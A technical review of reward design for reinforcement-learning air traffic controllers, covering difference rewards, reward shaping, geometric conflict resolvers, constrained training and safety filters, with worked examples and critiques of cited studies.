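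Badea and colleagues suggest that the network was trained on too few difficult situations to learn the value of altitude. The size of the penalty could be another reason. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 450 knots each are too close for about eight steps. If G counts each loss once, the total penalty for doing nothing is 80, while moving one aircraft to the secondary level for exactly those eight steps gives a penalty of 72. Moving it one step early raises the penalty to 81, which is worse than doing nothing. If G counts each loss once per aircraft, the penalty for doing nothing is 160 and changing level is clearly worthwhile, but the paper doesn't specify which count it uses.

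Adding uncertainty generally made the results worse. Losses rose from 0.52 to 0.83 per episode with a delay of up to three seconds before every action, and to 0.79 with wind and constant position errors of up to 500 metres. When position errors occurred only half the time, losses were 0.48, slightly below the original 0.52. Badea and colleagues offer several explanations, such as earlier avoidance, but each average covers 100 episodes, so the difference is 52 losses against 48 and could easily be chance.

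In these experiments, a network learned from a shared reward with ten or twenty aircraft. Badea and colleagues did not train the same network with individual rewards, so the experiments don't show whether sharing the reward helped.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

A difference reward keeps the sector-wide total but removes the part that an aircraft did not influence. For agent i it is

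Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z − zᵢ + cᵢ),

where z is the state of the whole system. In the second term, a fixed constant cᵢ replaces everything that agent i affects. If the constant stands for an absent aircraft, Dᵢ is the total reward minus what the total would have been without that aircraft. The second term doesn't depend on what the aircraft does, so any choice that raises Dᵢ raises G by the same amount.

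In the example with A, B and C, suppose the reward is −10 for a loss of separation, −1 for a turn and −2 for slowing down. If A keeps its speed, B turns and loses separation from C, so the total reward is −11. If A slows down, the total is −2. C may also meet a storm later in its flight, and the resulting delay adds −12 whatever A does.

| A's choice | Storm | A's individual reward | Shared reward G | G without A | A's difference reward |
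|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | no | 0 | −11 | 0 | −11 |
| Slow down | no | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Keep speed | yes | 0 | −23 | −12 | −11 |
| Slow down | yes | −2 | −14 | −12 | −2 |

A's individual reward is higher when it keeps its speed, which is the wrong choice. The shared reward is higher when A slows down in the same weather, but single episodes can mislead because slowing down on a stormy day scores −14 and keeping speed on a clear day scores −11. The difference reward is −11 for keeping speed and −2 for slowing down in any weather, so A needs far fewer episodes to learn which choice is better.

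When calculating G without A, the simulator has to let the other aircraft react to A's absence. If it removes A but replays B's turn, B still loses separation from C, so G without A is also −11 on a clear day. A's difference reward for keeping its speed is then 0, and it has the same fault as the individual reward. For a separation controller, this means rerunning the simulation once per aircraft, with that aircraft removed, for long enough to see how the others respond.

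Difference rewards also don't split the total penalty among the aircraft. When A keeps its speed on a clear day, A and B each receive −11. C receives −10, because B would have turned even without C. These rewards sum to −32, although the actual total is −11. This doesn't harm training, but an authority could not use them to bill operators for the disruption they cause.

### Difference rewards in traffic flow management

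The main air traffic evidence for difference rewards comes from older work on flow management, which belongs to the strategic layer. *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007) tested these rewards in FACET, NASA's simulator of US air traffic. Each agent set the spacing between aircraft approaching its assigned fix, a point on the ground that flight plans pass over. Congestion was up to 45% lower with personalised rewards than with a shared reward.

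Tumer and Agogino (2008), in *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, added two other ways to control traffic, ground delays and rerouting. Their system reward is

G = −[(1 − α)B + αC],

where B is the penalty for delay, C is the penalty for exceeding a sector's capacity, and α is 0.5. In each experiment, 40 agents managed 300 aircraft over five hours, with one lightly congested area and one heavily congested area. Agents with difference rewards reduced congestion by up to 80% compared with agents that all received G. The reduction was up to 85% compared with choosing the best of many random plans, which the paper describes as a current industry approach.

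Agents trained on G did particularly badly with ground delays. An agent could hold flights for zero, two or four hours, but if all the agents chose the same delay, the congestion would occur later. Each agent's choice was useful only in combination with the other agents' choices, so an agent trained on G had great difficulty identifying its own contribution.

The "up to" figures are best cases. The results are good evidence about credit assignment but provide little evidence about safety, because a breach of sector capacity is much more frequent and less serious than a loss of separation. They also required a lot of simulation, since an exact difference reward needs a separate run for each agent. Tumer and Agogino also tested an estimate that needs only one run per time step, and agents using it performed considerably better than those trained on G.

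Later work tried to reduce the computation further. In *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning*, Proper and Tumer trained a model to approximate G so that difference rewards could be calculated quickly, and reported significant improvements in two air traffic problems. In *Addressing Hard Constraints in the Air Traffic Problem*, Curran and Tumer (2013) dealt with limits that a plan must never break. They divided the agents into groups, which made the computation up to 1,000 times faster than simply enforcing the limits, and their method performed up to 30% better than a greedy scheduler.

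### What shaping preserves with several learners

When several aircraft learn at once, potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per aircraft, in which no aircraft can increase its return by changing only its own policy.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that shaping with a potential preserves the set of equilibria. Hold every other agent's policy fixed. The shaping terms then cancel as they do for a single learner, and the agent's return changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever policy it chooses. Its best response is therefore the same with or without shaping. Since this is true of every agent, the equilibria are the same too, even if only some agents receive shaping. (In traffic simulations, aircraft leave at different times,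 so each one's potential has to be zero when that aircraft's own episode ends.)

A game can have several equilibria, however, and shaping can change which one the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe option worth 9 and a risky one. If it takes the risk, each agent then picks a or b, and they receive 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. The three equilibria are taking the safe option, matching on a, and matching on b.

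| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | to match in 72% of runs |
| Potential that favours matching | to match in every run |
| Potential that favours mismatching | the safe option |
| Bonuses for mismatching, not potential-based | to mismatch |

The misleading potential stopped the agents from reaching the best outcome, although it never made mismatching an equilibrium. Early in training, it probably led them to mismatch so often that the risky option looked bad. The bonuses in the last row did more damage because they changed the game. With bonuses of 10 for taking the risk and 30 for mismatching, the agents gained 30 overall by mismatching and only 20 by matching.

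A proximity penalty like D2MAV-A's isn't potential-based either, so it can change the equilibria among aircraft. Even a correct potential leaves the choice among equilibria partly to chance. For example, the controller trained by Badea and colleagues had a strong bias toward turning aircraft left when a loss of separation was imminent. That works when both aircraft use the same network, because two aircraft meeting head-on pass safely if both turn left. They also pass safely if both turn right, as the international rules of the air require. The reward scores both solutions equally, but an aircraft that turns left could meet a human pilot who turns right, and both would move to the same side.

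A designer could use a potential to steer training toward right turns, or penalise left turns in the base reward. The penalty would make the preference part of the task, whereas the potential would only make agents more likely to learn right turns. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combined potentials with difference rewards and reported better results than with difference rewards alone.

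### Operators with different rewards

Companies sharing an airspace may not agree on a reward. Suppose an air taxi and a cargo drone from different companies are about to cross, and one has to slow down. Slowing down reduces the drone's reward by 1 and the taxi's by 4. If neither slows down, they lose separation and each receives a penalty of 10.

There are two equilibria in which each aircraft has a fixed plan: either only the drone slows or only the taxi does. Both are safe, but each puts the whole penalty for slowing on one operator. A shared reward would favour slowing the drone, because the total penalty is then 1 instead of 4. With separate rewards, training can lead to either outcome.

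The taxi operator can gain by lowering its own penalty for a loss of separation to 3. Slowing down would reduce the taxi's reward by more than that, so the taxi gets a higher reward by keeping its speed, whatever the drone does. The drone's best response is to slow every time, which keeps the aircraft separated without delaying the taxi. But if the drone's operator responds by cutting its own penalty below 1, neither aircraft slows and they lose separation. Competing operators can each have a reason to choose a penalty ratio that would be dangerous if everyone used it, which is an argument for a common minimum ratio.

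Even without such tactics, safe separation can be unfair. When Sharifi and colleagues simulated fleets with different learned policies in the same airspace, the fleets stayed safely separated, but the equilibrium they reached favoured one of them. Isufaj and colleagues also caution that their assumption of cooperative aircraft may not hold in practice, since some aircraft might be unwilling to make certain manoeuvres.

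### Separation and fairness in corridors

*Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors*, a June 2026 study from MIT, tested whether aircraft could organise themselves without a central controller. Simulated fixed-wing aircraft had to enter a corridor 600 metres wide, keep 300 metres apart and reach a goal within 150 seconds. The reward for each aircraft depends on its spacing from the aircraft ahead and behind, and on its progress through the corridor, with a further penalty for coming closer than 300 metres. (The printed formula adds the spacing term instead of subtracting it, which would reward closeness, but the text calls it a penalty.)

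The researchers trained the policy with three aircraft and tested it with three, five and ten, in 100 episodes for each case.

| Layout | Corridor time below minimum separation, with 3 / 5 / 10 aircraft | Aircraft that reached the goal, with 3 / 5 / 10 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| One corridor | 1% / 8% / 14% | 99% / 94% / 92% |
| Two in succession | 1% / 6% / 17% | 98% / 97% / 83% |
| One that splits | 2% / 7% / 12% | 90% / 88% / 87% |

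No aircraft collided, and the aircraft stayed inside the corridor boundaries at least 94% of the time. But with ten aircraft, they spent between an eighth and a sixth of their time in the corridor closer together than the minimum separation. The study doesn't simulate the tactical system that would have to intervene at those moments. If it intervened this often, that system would be responsible for much of the separation, and its manoeuvres could disturb the flow that the aircraft had learned to form.

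It is harder to tell how serious the violations were. With three aircraft, the study lists the average shortfall from 300 metres as 0, with a standard deviation of 36 to 48 metres. It also states that this average includes only moments with a shortfall. These statements can't both be true, because shortfalls that average almost nothing can't vary that much.

The study didn't measure fairness. Its results are averages over all aircraft, so they don't show whether delays were spread evenly. In the two-corridor layout with ten aircraft, 17% of the aircraft, or nearly two per episode, failed to reach the goal in time. These could have been different aircraft each time or always the ones that started furthest back. The same group had earlier trained agents to balance fairness and efficiency in other tasks, but the corridor reward has no term for fairness.

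Adding rewards together doesn't produce fairness by itself. If the penalty is 1 per minute of delay, delaying one aircraft by ten minutes gives the same total penalty as delaying ten aircraft by one minute each. Squaring each aircraft's delay changes the totals to 100 and 10, so training would favour spreading the delay. But the penalty for a single ten-minute delay rises from 10 to 100, so a penalty of 50 for a loss of separation no longer outweighs it.

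## Keeping separation outside the reward: geometric resolvers and safety filters

If separation is one term in a summed reward, the penalties for enough delay or detour can outweigh it. A larger penalty for losing separation only increases the delay or detour needed to do so. Some designers therefore take part of the separation rule out of the reward. A formula or precomputed table determines how to keep aircraft apart, and the network learns something else, such as when to start an avoidance manoeuvre or how to plan a flight that seldom needs one.

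### Avoiding by geometry

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have built several drone studies around a formula called Modified Voltage Potential, or MVP. It assumes that both aircraft will keep their present speed and heading. With d as their relative position and v as their relative velocity, they will be closest after a time

t = −(d · v)/|v|².

If the predicted distance at that moment is below the separation minimum, MVP treats the two predicted positions as if they repelled each other. It finds the shortest shift that would take its own aircraft out of the other's protected zone, divides the shift by t, and adds the result to the aircraft's velocity.

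Suppose two drones must stay 50 metres apart and will pass within 20 metres of each other in a minute. Each shifts by 30 metres, which takes a velocity change of 0.5 metres per second. With six seconds left, the same shift would take a change of 5 metres per second. The geometry dictates that the drones move in opposite directions, so they cooperate without exchanging messages, and either drone's manoeuvre would be enough by itself.

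When a drone has several conflicts at once, MVP adds up the velocity changes, which may cancel out if there is one intruder on each side. Each avoiding drone also moves into airspace where it can meet others, so in dense traffic one manoeuvre leads to another.

### A learner that only sets the parameters

MVP normally runs with a fixed look-ahead time, beyond which it ignores conflicts, and a fixed list of what it may change. In *Improving Algorithm Conflict Resolution Manoeuvres with Reinforcement Learning*, Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2022) kept MVP's formula and trained a network with soft actor-critic to choose these settings for each conflict. The network selects a look-ahead time between 0 and 600 seconds and whether MVP may change heading, speed and, in one version, altitude. MVP then calculates the manoeuvre.

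The learner can't invent a manoeuvre, so the worst it can do is leave one out or time it badly. It still has considerable control, because with a look-ahead of a few seconds, MVP ignores nearly every conflict. In some training situations, the hybrid held its course where MVP with its usual settings would have manoeuvred.

All the drones share a reward of −1 for a loss of separation and 0 otherwise. Without avoidance, the 576 drones in the training traffic had about 600 losses of separation in 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the resulting credit assignment problem to lengthen training, but accepted it to keep the reward simple.

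The reward has no term for delay or distance, so there is no penalty ratio to set incorrectly. The only limit on detours is that MVP tends toward the smallest shift.

The tests used 2, 4 and 6 drones per square nautical mile, all cruising at the same altitude, with separation minimums of 50 metres horizontally and 50 feet vertically. Training had used only the middle density. The hybrid had fewer losses of separation than MVP alone at all three densities. It's hard to say how large the gain was, since the counts are given only in a plot and come from only three sets of routes at each density.

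The hybrid also had considerably more conflicts and longer flights. It usually started avoiding conflicts earlier than MVP's standard 300 seconds, and the extra manoeuvres brought drones into new ones. The remaining losses of separation were slightly more severe, perhaps because the hybrid had prevented the mildest ones.

When the learner could change only heading and speed, its average look-ahead was 426 seconds. Ribeiro and colleagues tried the learner's averages as fixed settings for MVP, and MVP did no better than before. This suggests that the gain came from varying the settings between conflicts.

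When it could change altitude, the learner climbed or descended in about half of all cases, mostly to resolve urgent conflicts. The test probably makes the method look better than it is, because all the traffic cruised at one level and a drone could escape it by climbing. It couldn't do that in airspace with several busy levels.

The simulated drones also had exact data on each other's positions and speeds. At 15 metres per second, a drone flies about 6.4 kilometres in 426 seconds. Over that distance, a heading error of half a degree shifts its predicted position by 56 metres, more than the minimum horizontal separation. Ribeiro and colleagues expect that a learner trained with such errors would choose shorter look-ahead times, but they haven't tested this.

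### Training when losses are rare

A network that controls the aircraft directly doesn't reliably outperform a geometric method. Ribeiro (2023) concludes in the doctoral thesis *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning cannot yet outperform geometric methods. One reason may be that good training data contain few losses of separation to learn from.

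Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024), in *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*, examined this with drones that climb or descend through sixteen layers of cruising traffic. About one drone in twenty was changing layers at any time, and only those drones avoided others, while the rest flew straight on. The learner controlled climb rate, speed and heading, and its reward was −0.25 per step for each loss of separation in progress. They trained a separate learner for each traffic density, and the table compares these learners with a version of MVP.

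| Drones per square nautical mile | Losses per 1,000 manoeuvres, geometry | Losses per 1,000 manoeuvres, learner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.6 | 5.0 | +87.5% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 5.2 | +86.3% |
| 100 | 7.7 | 6.4 | −17.3% |
| 150 | 12.3 | 12.0 | −2.5% |
| 200 | 18.2 | 20.4 | +12.3% |
| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 | −29.9% |

At the two lowest densities, the learner lost separation nearly twice as often as the formula. Groot and colleagues conclude that learning copes better as traffic gets denser, and the results at the lowest and highest densities support this. The results in between are uneven. The learner was ahead at 100, about level at 150 and behind again at 200, which could be chance variation between training runs.

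Part of the learner's deficit arises because the reward penalises every step spent in a loss of separation, while the table of test results counts each loss once. A single four-step loss brings a penalty of 1.0 and two one-step losses bring 0.5 in total, so the reward favours the two short losses, although the table counts them as two losses instead of one. When Groot and colleagues compared returns instead, the learners did better against the formula.

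They then trained a learner at 2,000 drones per square nautical mile, almost seven times the highest test density. Nobody expects such traffic, but it makes losses of separation common in the training data without changing the reward. At almost every test density, this learner had fewer losses than both the formula and the learner trained at that density. At the lowest densities, it only roughly equalled the formula, and its losses were more severe than at higher densities.

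Training in heavy traffic also changed how the drones flew. A learner trained at 25 slowed its climb when it met heavy traffic, as if waiting for a gap. That works in nearly empty layers but exposes the drone to more traffic in full ones. The learner trained at 2,000 had fewer conflicts as well as fewer losses, even though the reward did not include conflicts.

When training traffic is far denser than traffic in service, any given course is more dangerous in training. If the reward also included a term for delay, the network would learn to accept delay to avoid risks that are mostly absent in service. Groot and colleagues avoided this problem because their reward had only one term.

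In *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning*, Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues gave learners +1 for reaching the target layer and −1 for a loss of separation. A learner that controlled speed and heading had fewer losses than MVP with the same controls, even though a larger share of its conflicts ended in a loss (0.33%, compared with 0.15% for MVP). The learner must therefore have had less than half as many conflicts. It avoided them by keeping extra distance from drones that were not yet in conflict with it.

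The version that could also change its climb rate had more conflicts than the one that controlled only speed and heading. It could have copied the speed-and-heading policy exactly, but it settled on slow climbs.

In Ribeiro's earlier work, by contrast, the learner did worse than MVP in heavy traffic. The difference may arise because every drone manoeuvred in Ribeiro's simulations, while most drones in the studies of layer changes flew straight. Those drones were easy to predict, and MVP lost the benefit of having both drones move apart.

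### A limit on the average

None of these controllers comes with a stated level of safety. In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer can state one as a limit b on the expected cost J_C. The cost is separate from the reward, and here it is 1 for each loss of separation. The goal is to find the policy that maximises the expected return while keeping J_C at or below b.

The usual way to solve this brings the penalty back in another form. A number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, multiplies the cost, and training maximises

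J_R − λ(J_C − b),

where J_R is the expected return from everything except separation. After each batch of flights, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured J_C − b)),

with η as a small step size. If the limit is one loss per 1,000 flights and the batch had three, λ rises and the next update penalises losses more heavily. If there were none, it falls. So λ does the job of the penalty for a loss, and the designer chooses an acceptable rate of losses instead of guessing the penalty that would produce it.

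This is an improvement, since an authority can discuss a rate more easily than a ratio between two penalties. But the limit applies to the average over all flights. A policy that always loses separation in one kind of encounter still satisfies a limit of one in 1,000, provided that this encounter occurs in no more than one flight in 1,000 and the policy never loses separation elsewhere. And whenever preventing more losses would delay flights, the optimal policy loses separation as often as the limit allows.

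Discounting weakens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a limit of one loss of separation in 1,000 flights would allow nearly three if each occurred 100 steps into its flight.

Training with realistic limits is also hard. Suppose the limit is one loss in 100,000 flights and the policy meets it exactly. Then 99% of 1,000-flight batches would contain no loss, so λ would fall slightly after almost every batch and jump after the occasional batch with a loss. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training is often unstable in practice, although the theory is sound under certain assumptions. The paper instead uses a safety filter, which checks each action as the aircraft flies.

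### A filter for one pair of aircraft

The filter relies on a control barrier function. This is a function B of the state that is zero or positive where the aircraft are safe and negative where they are not. It must also leave a way out: in every safe state, at least one available action has to satisfy

dB/dt ≥ −κB,

where κ is a positive constant. In words, B may fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero. With κ at 0.1 per second, B can fall by at most 10 per second when it is 100, by 1 per second when it is 10, and not at all when it is 0. It therefore never becomes negative.

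In a simplified example, two drones fly straight at each other and can change speed instantly. B is the distance between them minus the separation minimum. If B is 100 metres, they may close at no more than 10 metres per second. The learned policy has each fly toward the other at 7 metres per second, a closing speed of 14. The filter selects the permitted pair of actions with the smallest sum of squared changes, which slows each drone by 2 metres per second. If the policy had proposed a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the filter would have changed nothing.

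Distance alone is not enough to judge whether real aircraft can stay separated. The air taxis that Choi and colleagues simulated cannot fly slower than 60 knots, and at their normal 110 knots they need a turning radius of about 570 metres. Two of them can therefore be well outside the separation minimum and already be unable to avoid breaching it.

The filter therefore uses a different B. For each relative position, heading and pair of speeds, B is the smallest distance the two aircraft would reach if both avoided each other as well as they could from then on, minus the separation minimum. Like the tables of ACAS X, these values come from dynamic programming before any flight. Computing them takes less than an hour on one graphics processor. ACAS X averages over what the other aircraft might do, whereas this calculation assumes that it cooperates. Choi and colleagues also describe a version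 for an uncooperative intruder. This version has to intervene earlier because it assumes that the intruder does all it can to reduce the separation.

Unlike a finite penalty, this filter guarantees that two aircraft using it never lose separation, whatever the policy proposes, provided that B starts at zero or above and the assumptions hold.

### When two corrections contradict each other

The guarantee no longer holds with three aircraft. Suppose an air taxi must turn right at 3 degrees per second or more to stay clear of one neighbour, and left at 3 degrees per second or more to stay clear of another. It can easily meet either condition alone, but not both at once. MVP has the same problem when two velocity changes cancel out.

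Choi and colleagues simulated three air taxis that came too close even though each pair started in a state from which it could have avoided a loss of separation, and all three aircraft tried to avoid each other. Specialists call such states leaky corners because they are unsafe even though they lie where the safe regions for two pairs overlap.

In principle, a computer could calculate B for three aircraft together, but this would take nine variables instead of the five needed for a pair. With 20 values for each variable, the table would grow from 3.2 million entries to 512 billion. A fourth aircraft would add another four variables.

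In flight, the filter calculates B for every neighbour in range and corrects the action only for the one with the lowest value. The learned policy therefore has to keep the aircraft out of places where it would need two corrections at once.

Choi and colleagues calculated a distance R beyond which a neighbour poses no threat to an aircraft, however the neighbour manoeuvres. For a separation minimum of 2,200 feet, R is 4,600 feet. They proved that an aircraft can avoid all its neighbours at once if it can still avoid each one separately and at most one of them poses a threat in this worst case. The aircraft can coordinate with that neighbour, and the others can stay clear of the aircraft whatever it does. But the result covers only that aircraft's own encounters, so its neighbours might still come into conflict with each other.

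The reward turns this into a penalty that applies only when two or more neighbours are within R:

Σ (R − dⱼ) × max(0, −pⱼ · vⱼ).

Here dⱼ is the distance to neighbour j, pⱼ its relative position and vⱼ its relative velocity. The second factor is zero unless the neighbour is getting closer. Two aircraft on parallel tracks are not penalised, unlike under the distance penalties of Brittain and Wei. A head-on pair with no other aircraft nearby also incurs no penalty, since the filter can handle it.

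The remaining terms reward following the route and reaching the goal, and no term penalises a loss of separation. The published formula omits the weight of the crowding penalty, so a reader can't work out how long a detour the penalty justifies. A badly chosen weight should matter less here than in an ordinary reward, because the filter still acts if the policy steers an aircraft into crowded airspace.

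Choi and colleagues keep the filter and the penalty switched off for the first half of training. They then switch both on with a separation minimum of zero and raise it gradually, so that the policy learns to navigate before it has to maintain separation.

### Tests with air taxis and small drones

The air taxi simulations used routes around San Francisco Bay and a minimum separation of 1,500 feet. Either eight aircraft merged into one corridor, or sixteen flew along two crossing corridors. The policies compared included one trained without the filter or the penalty and one trained with only the filter. All of them apparently used the filter during testing. The table shows averages over 25 episodes, and its last two columns give shares of the recorded flight data.

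| Scenario and training | Travel time | Separation lost | Several neighbours within R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, neither | 676 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merge, filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merge, filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing, neither | 987 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing, filter only | 781 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Crossing, filter and penalty | 661 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

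The full method cut travel times by a third in both scenarios. In the crossing, the share of data with a loss of separation was practically the same as for the policy trained with neither. The aircraft still spent less total time below the minimum separation, because their flights were shorter. If the shares count each aircraft's flying time, the total for all sixteen aircraft was about 6 seconds per episode, compared with about 9 for the other policy.

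Wind, faulty sensors and slow pilots can't explain the six seconds, because the tests included none of them. The filter's guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft, and the traffic was dense enough to bring more than two into conflict at once. Choi and colleagues describe the scenarios as emergencies in which central traffic control has failed during a busy period, and expect normal operations to be safer.

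In simulations with small drones, the filter did better. Choi and colleagues trained three methods with four drones and tested them with eight. A method that learns its barrier function from experience lost separation in 9.1% of the data. For one with a standard hand-designed barrier function, the figure was 8.8%. Their own method never lost separation in 25 episodes, but it had an advantage over the learned barrier because its filter was computed from the equations that moved the simulated drones.

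They also flew three real, palm-sized Crazyflie drones through two shared waypoints to separate landing spots. The filter was on in both flights, but the drones finished in 12.95 seconds with the full method and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. The second flight took longer because the filter kept one drone away from the others at a waypoint, and that drone had to come round again. The experiment shows that training with the filter can save time, but it provides little evidence about safety.

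### What the guarantee assumes

A proof about a pair of aircraft applies only to the equations that describe them. The filter works in two dimensions and assumes that an aircraft turns and accelerates exactly as commanded. A gust, a heavier load or a weak battery can make the real aircraft less agile than the equations predict, and B may then be positive even when no command can keep the pair separated.

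The filter also needs accurate relative positions and velocities. In the drone flights, an indoor motion-capture system measured them 100 times a second, and one laptop ran all three policies. Aircraft in service would rely on radar or on position reports, which arrive late or sometimes not at all.

Both aircraft must also act on the same solution. To split a correction between them, each needs to know what the other's policy has proposed, so they must either exchange proposals or be able to reproduce them. An aircraft without the filter breaks this assumption, and mixed traffic was already a weak point for the learned corridor controller of Brittain and colleagues.

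The assumption about response time may be the hardest to meet in ordinary air traffic control. Two air taxis meeting head-on at 110 knots each close at about 113 metres per second. If a pilot takes five seconds to respond, as in the simplest model behind ACAS X, the distance shrinks by 566 metres, more than the 1,500-foot (457-metre) minimum. Even the simulated air taxis received new commands only once a second, while the inequality for B has to hold continuously.

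Designers can allow for much of this by including the delay in the state or by assuming worse turns and larger position errors. Each allowance widens the zone in which the filter intervenes. Wider zones overlap more often, which can again produce contradictory corrections. A filter also can't detect whether the policy has encountered similar traffic before. Ribeiro's thesis calls for safeguards against unsafe actions in unfamiliar situations, and run-time checks on the policy's uncertainty address that need more directly than a filter does.

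### Leaning on the filter

A policy trained with a safety filter might learn to rely on it. If the filter always corrects dangerous actions in time, a policy that proposes them earns as much reward as one that avoids them, unless the corrections delay the flight.

The air taxi results are somewhat worrying. In both scenarios, training with the filter alone roughly doubled the share of data with several neighbours within R. In the crossing scenario, losses of separation rose from 0.058% to 0.129%. Crowding at the intersection from faster flights seems an unlikely cause, since the full method had the fastest flights and far fewer losses.

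For the small drones, by contrast, policies trained with the filter alone got into crowds less often than policies trained without it. In the training scenario, for example, this happened in 5.3% of the data instead of 8.7%. Perhaps the corrections delayed the drones enough that the policies learned to keep their distance. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that the air taxi results occurred because the policies relied on the filter.

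The obvious remedy is to penalise the policy whenever the filter changes its action, in proportion to the change. Choi and colleagues tried this with the small drones. Crowding fell by about half, but the drones reached an average of only 1.26 of their two waypoints, compared with 1.75 without the penalty, because they had learned to avoid corrections by keeping too far apart. With the penalty for approaching crowds, they reached 1.78 waypoints, though in these tests that penalty was only slightly better than none.

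A more direct test would simulate the trained policy with the filter off and count losses of separation, then turn the filter on and count its corrections. Choi and colleagues report neither count for the air taxis. These results matter most when an aircraft loses track of its neighbours, because the filter then has no relative position to work from and separation depends on what the policy has learned.

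## The NATS and Turing Institute agent: rewards for few instructions and predicted separation

Besides using a safety filter to correct a policy's output, a designer can write ensured separation into the reward, penalising the policy when two aircraft are on converging courses but still far apart. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, while also aiming for a policy that issues few instructions. Human controllers read instructions out over a shared radio frequency, so a policy that adjusts a heading every few seconds is no use to them. The work comes from the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which controls en-route traffic over the UK.

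### Two aircraft and five actions

The agent controls two Boeing 757s at 30,000 feet in an invented sector. The sector fits in a box 120 nautical miles across and has airways 20 nautical miles wide. Each aircraft starts near the beginning of a randomly chosen route. The simulator advances in steps of 6 seconds, the interval between UK radar updates, and an episode lasts 300 steps, or half an hour.

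One network, trained with PPO, controls both aircraft. At each step it can turn one of them 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing, which makes five actions. Carvell and colleagues estimate that a real controller has close to 200 actions for each aircraft, including 72 headings. They limited the network to five because networks learn faster with fewer choices.

The network receives ten numbers. Four describe each of the two aircraft: the turns needed to head towards each of the next two points on its route, its distance from the route's centreline, and the time since its last instruction. The other two are the distance between the aircraft and the direction from one to the other.

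None of the ten numbers gives the heading of one aircraft relative to the other. If both are on straight stretches of their routes and one is 20 nautical miles directly ahead of the other, the numbers are the same whether the aircraft ahead is flying away or straight towards the one behind. The network also has no memory, so it can't detect whether the distance is changing. The layout of the routes may make such ambiguities uncommon, but the safety reward depends on the difference between the two cases.

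### Staying on the route

On every step, an aircraft at distance c from its centreline, in nautical miles, receives

exp(−(c/6)²) − 1.

The penalty is 0 on the centreline, −0.22 at 3 nautical miles, −0.63 at 6 and −0.94 at 10, the edge of the airway. It rises fastest at about 4 nautical miles and has almost levelled off by 10, although Carvell and colleagues describe it as increasing sharply near the edge. An aircraft that has already left the airway therefore incurs little extra penalty by going further, so a separate bonus for staying inside the sector has to discourage that.

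### Damping and bursts

The damping term penalises instructions that follow each other too closely. With n as the number of steps since the last instruction, it is

n/10 − 1 if n is below 10, and 0 otherwise.

An isolated instruction incurs a total penalty of 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1 = 5.5 before weighting, counting from the step on which the agent issues it. If another instruction follows on the next step, the timer restarts and the total rises by only 1. Seven instructions on consecutive steps therefore incur a penalty of 11.5, compared with 38.5 if they are a minute apart. An agent that needs a 70-degree turn does best to issue the instructions for it on consecutive steps.

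A fixed penalty, like the 0.001 per speed change in Brittain and colleagues' reward, discourages instructions but does not encourage the agent to group them. As a side effect, the damping term also raises the penalty for correcting a turn after 30 seconds from 1 to 4, although a controller may need that time to see how the turn is working out.

The network's inputs include the time since the last instruction because the penalty depends on it. Without it, two situations with identical inputs could carry different penalties.

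### A penalty on where the aircraft will be

The safety term uses two distances in nautical miles: d, the current distance between the aircraft, and m, the smallest distance the simulator predicts as it projects their paths up to 150 nautical miles ahead. When d is below 150, the term is

−(1 − d/150) × exp(−(m/5)²).

The exponential factor is close to 1 when the aircraft are heading for a collision and close to 0 when they will pass well clear. The other factor increases the penalty as they approach each other. The table shows the penalty per step after multiplying by the weight of 2.0.

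| Predicted smallest distance | Penalty when 100 nautical miles apart | Penalty when 10 nautical miles apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Brittain and Wei's distance penalty ranked the head-on pair at 8 nautical miles as slightly safer than the parallel pair at 6. The predicted-separation term correctly penalizes the head-on pair more, at 1.89 per step compared with 0.45 for the parallel pair.

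The safety term also counteracts the incentive to wait that comes from discounting. Two aircraft flying head-on at 480 knots each, starting 100 nautical miles apart, take 59 steps to reach the separation minimum. If the agent does nothing, the safety penalties add up to about 77 points before separation is lost, whereas a burst of three turns incurs a damping penalty of 2.25. The centreline term, however, encourages waiting, because an aircraft 6 nautical miles off its route loses 0.63 points per step, almost as much as the safety penalty for a head-on conflict 100 nautical miles away. The best moment to start a detour therefore depends on the weights, not on a rule about when controllers should act.

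The penalty does not jump at the separation minimum. When the aircraft are close together, the penalty per step is only about 0.06 higher for a predicted distance of 4.9 nautical miles than for a legal 5.1. The parallel pair at 6 nautical miles accumulates as much penalty in three minutes as a pair 3 nautical miles apart does in ten steps, even though the parallel pair will stay legally separated. The reversal in the earlier crossing example can therefore still occur.

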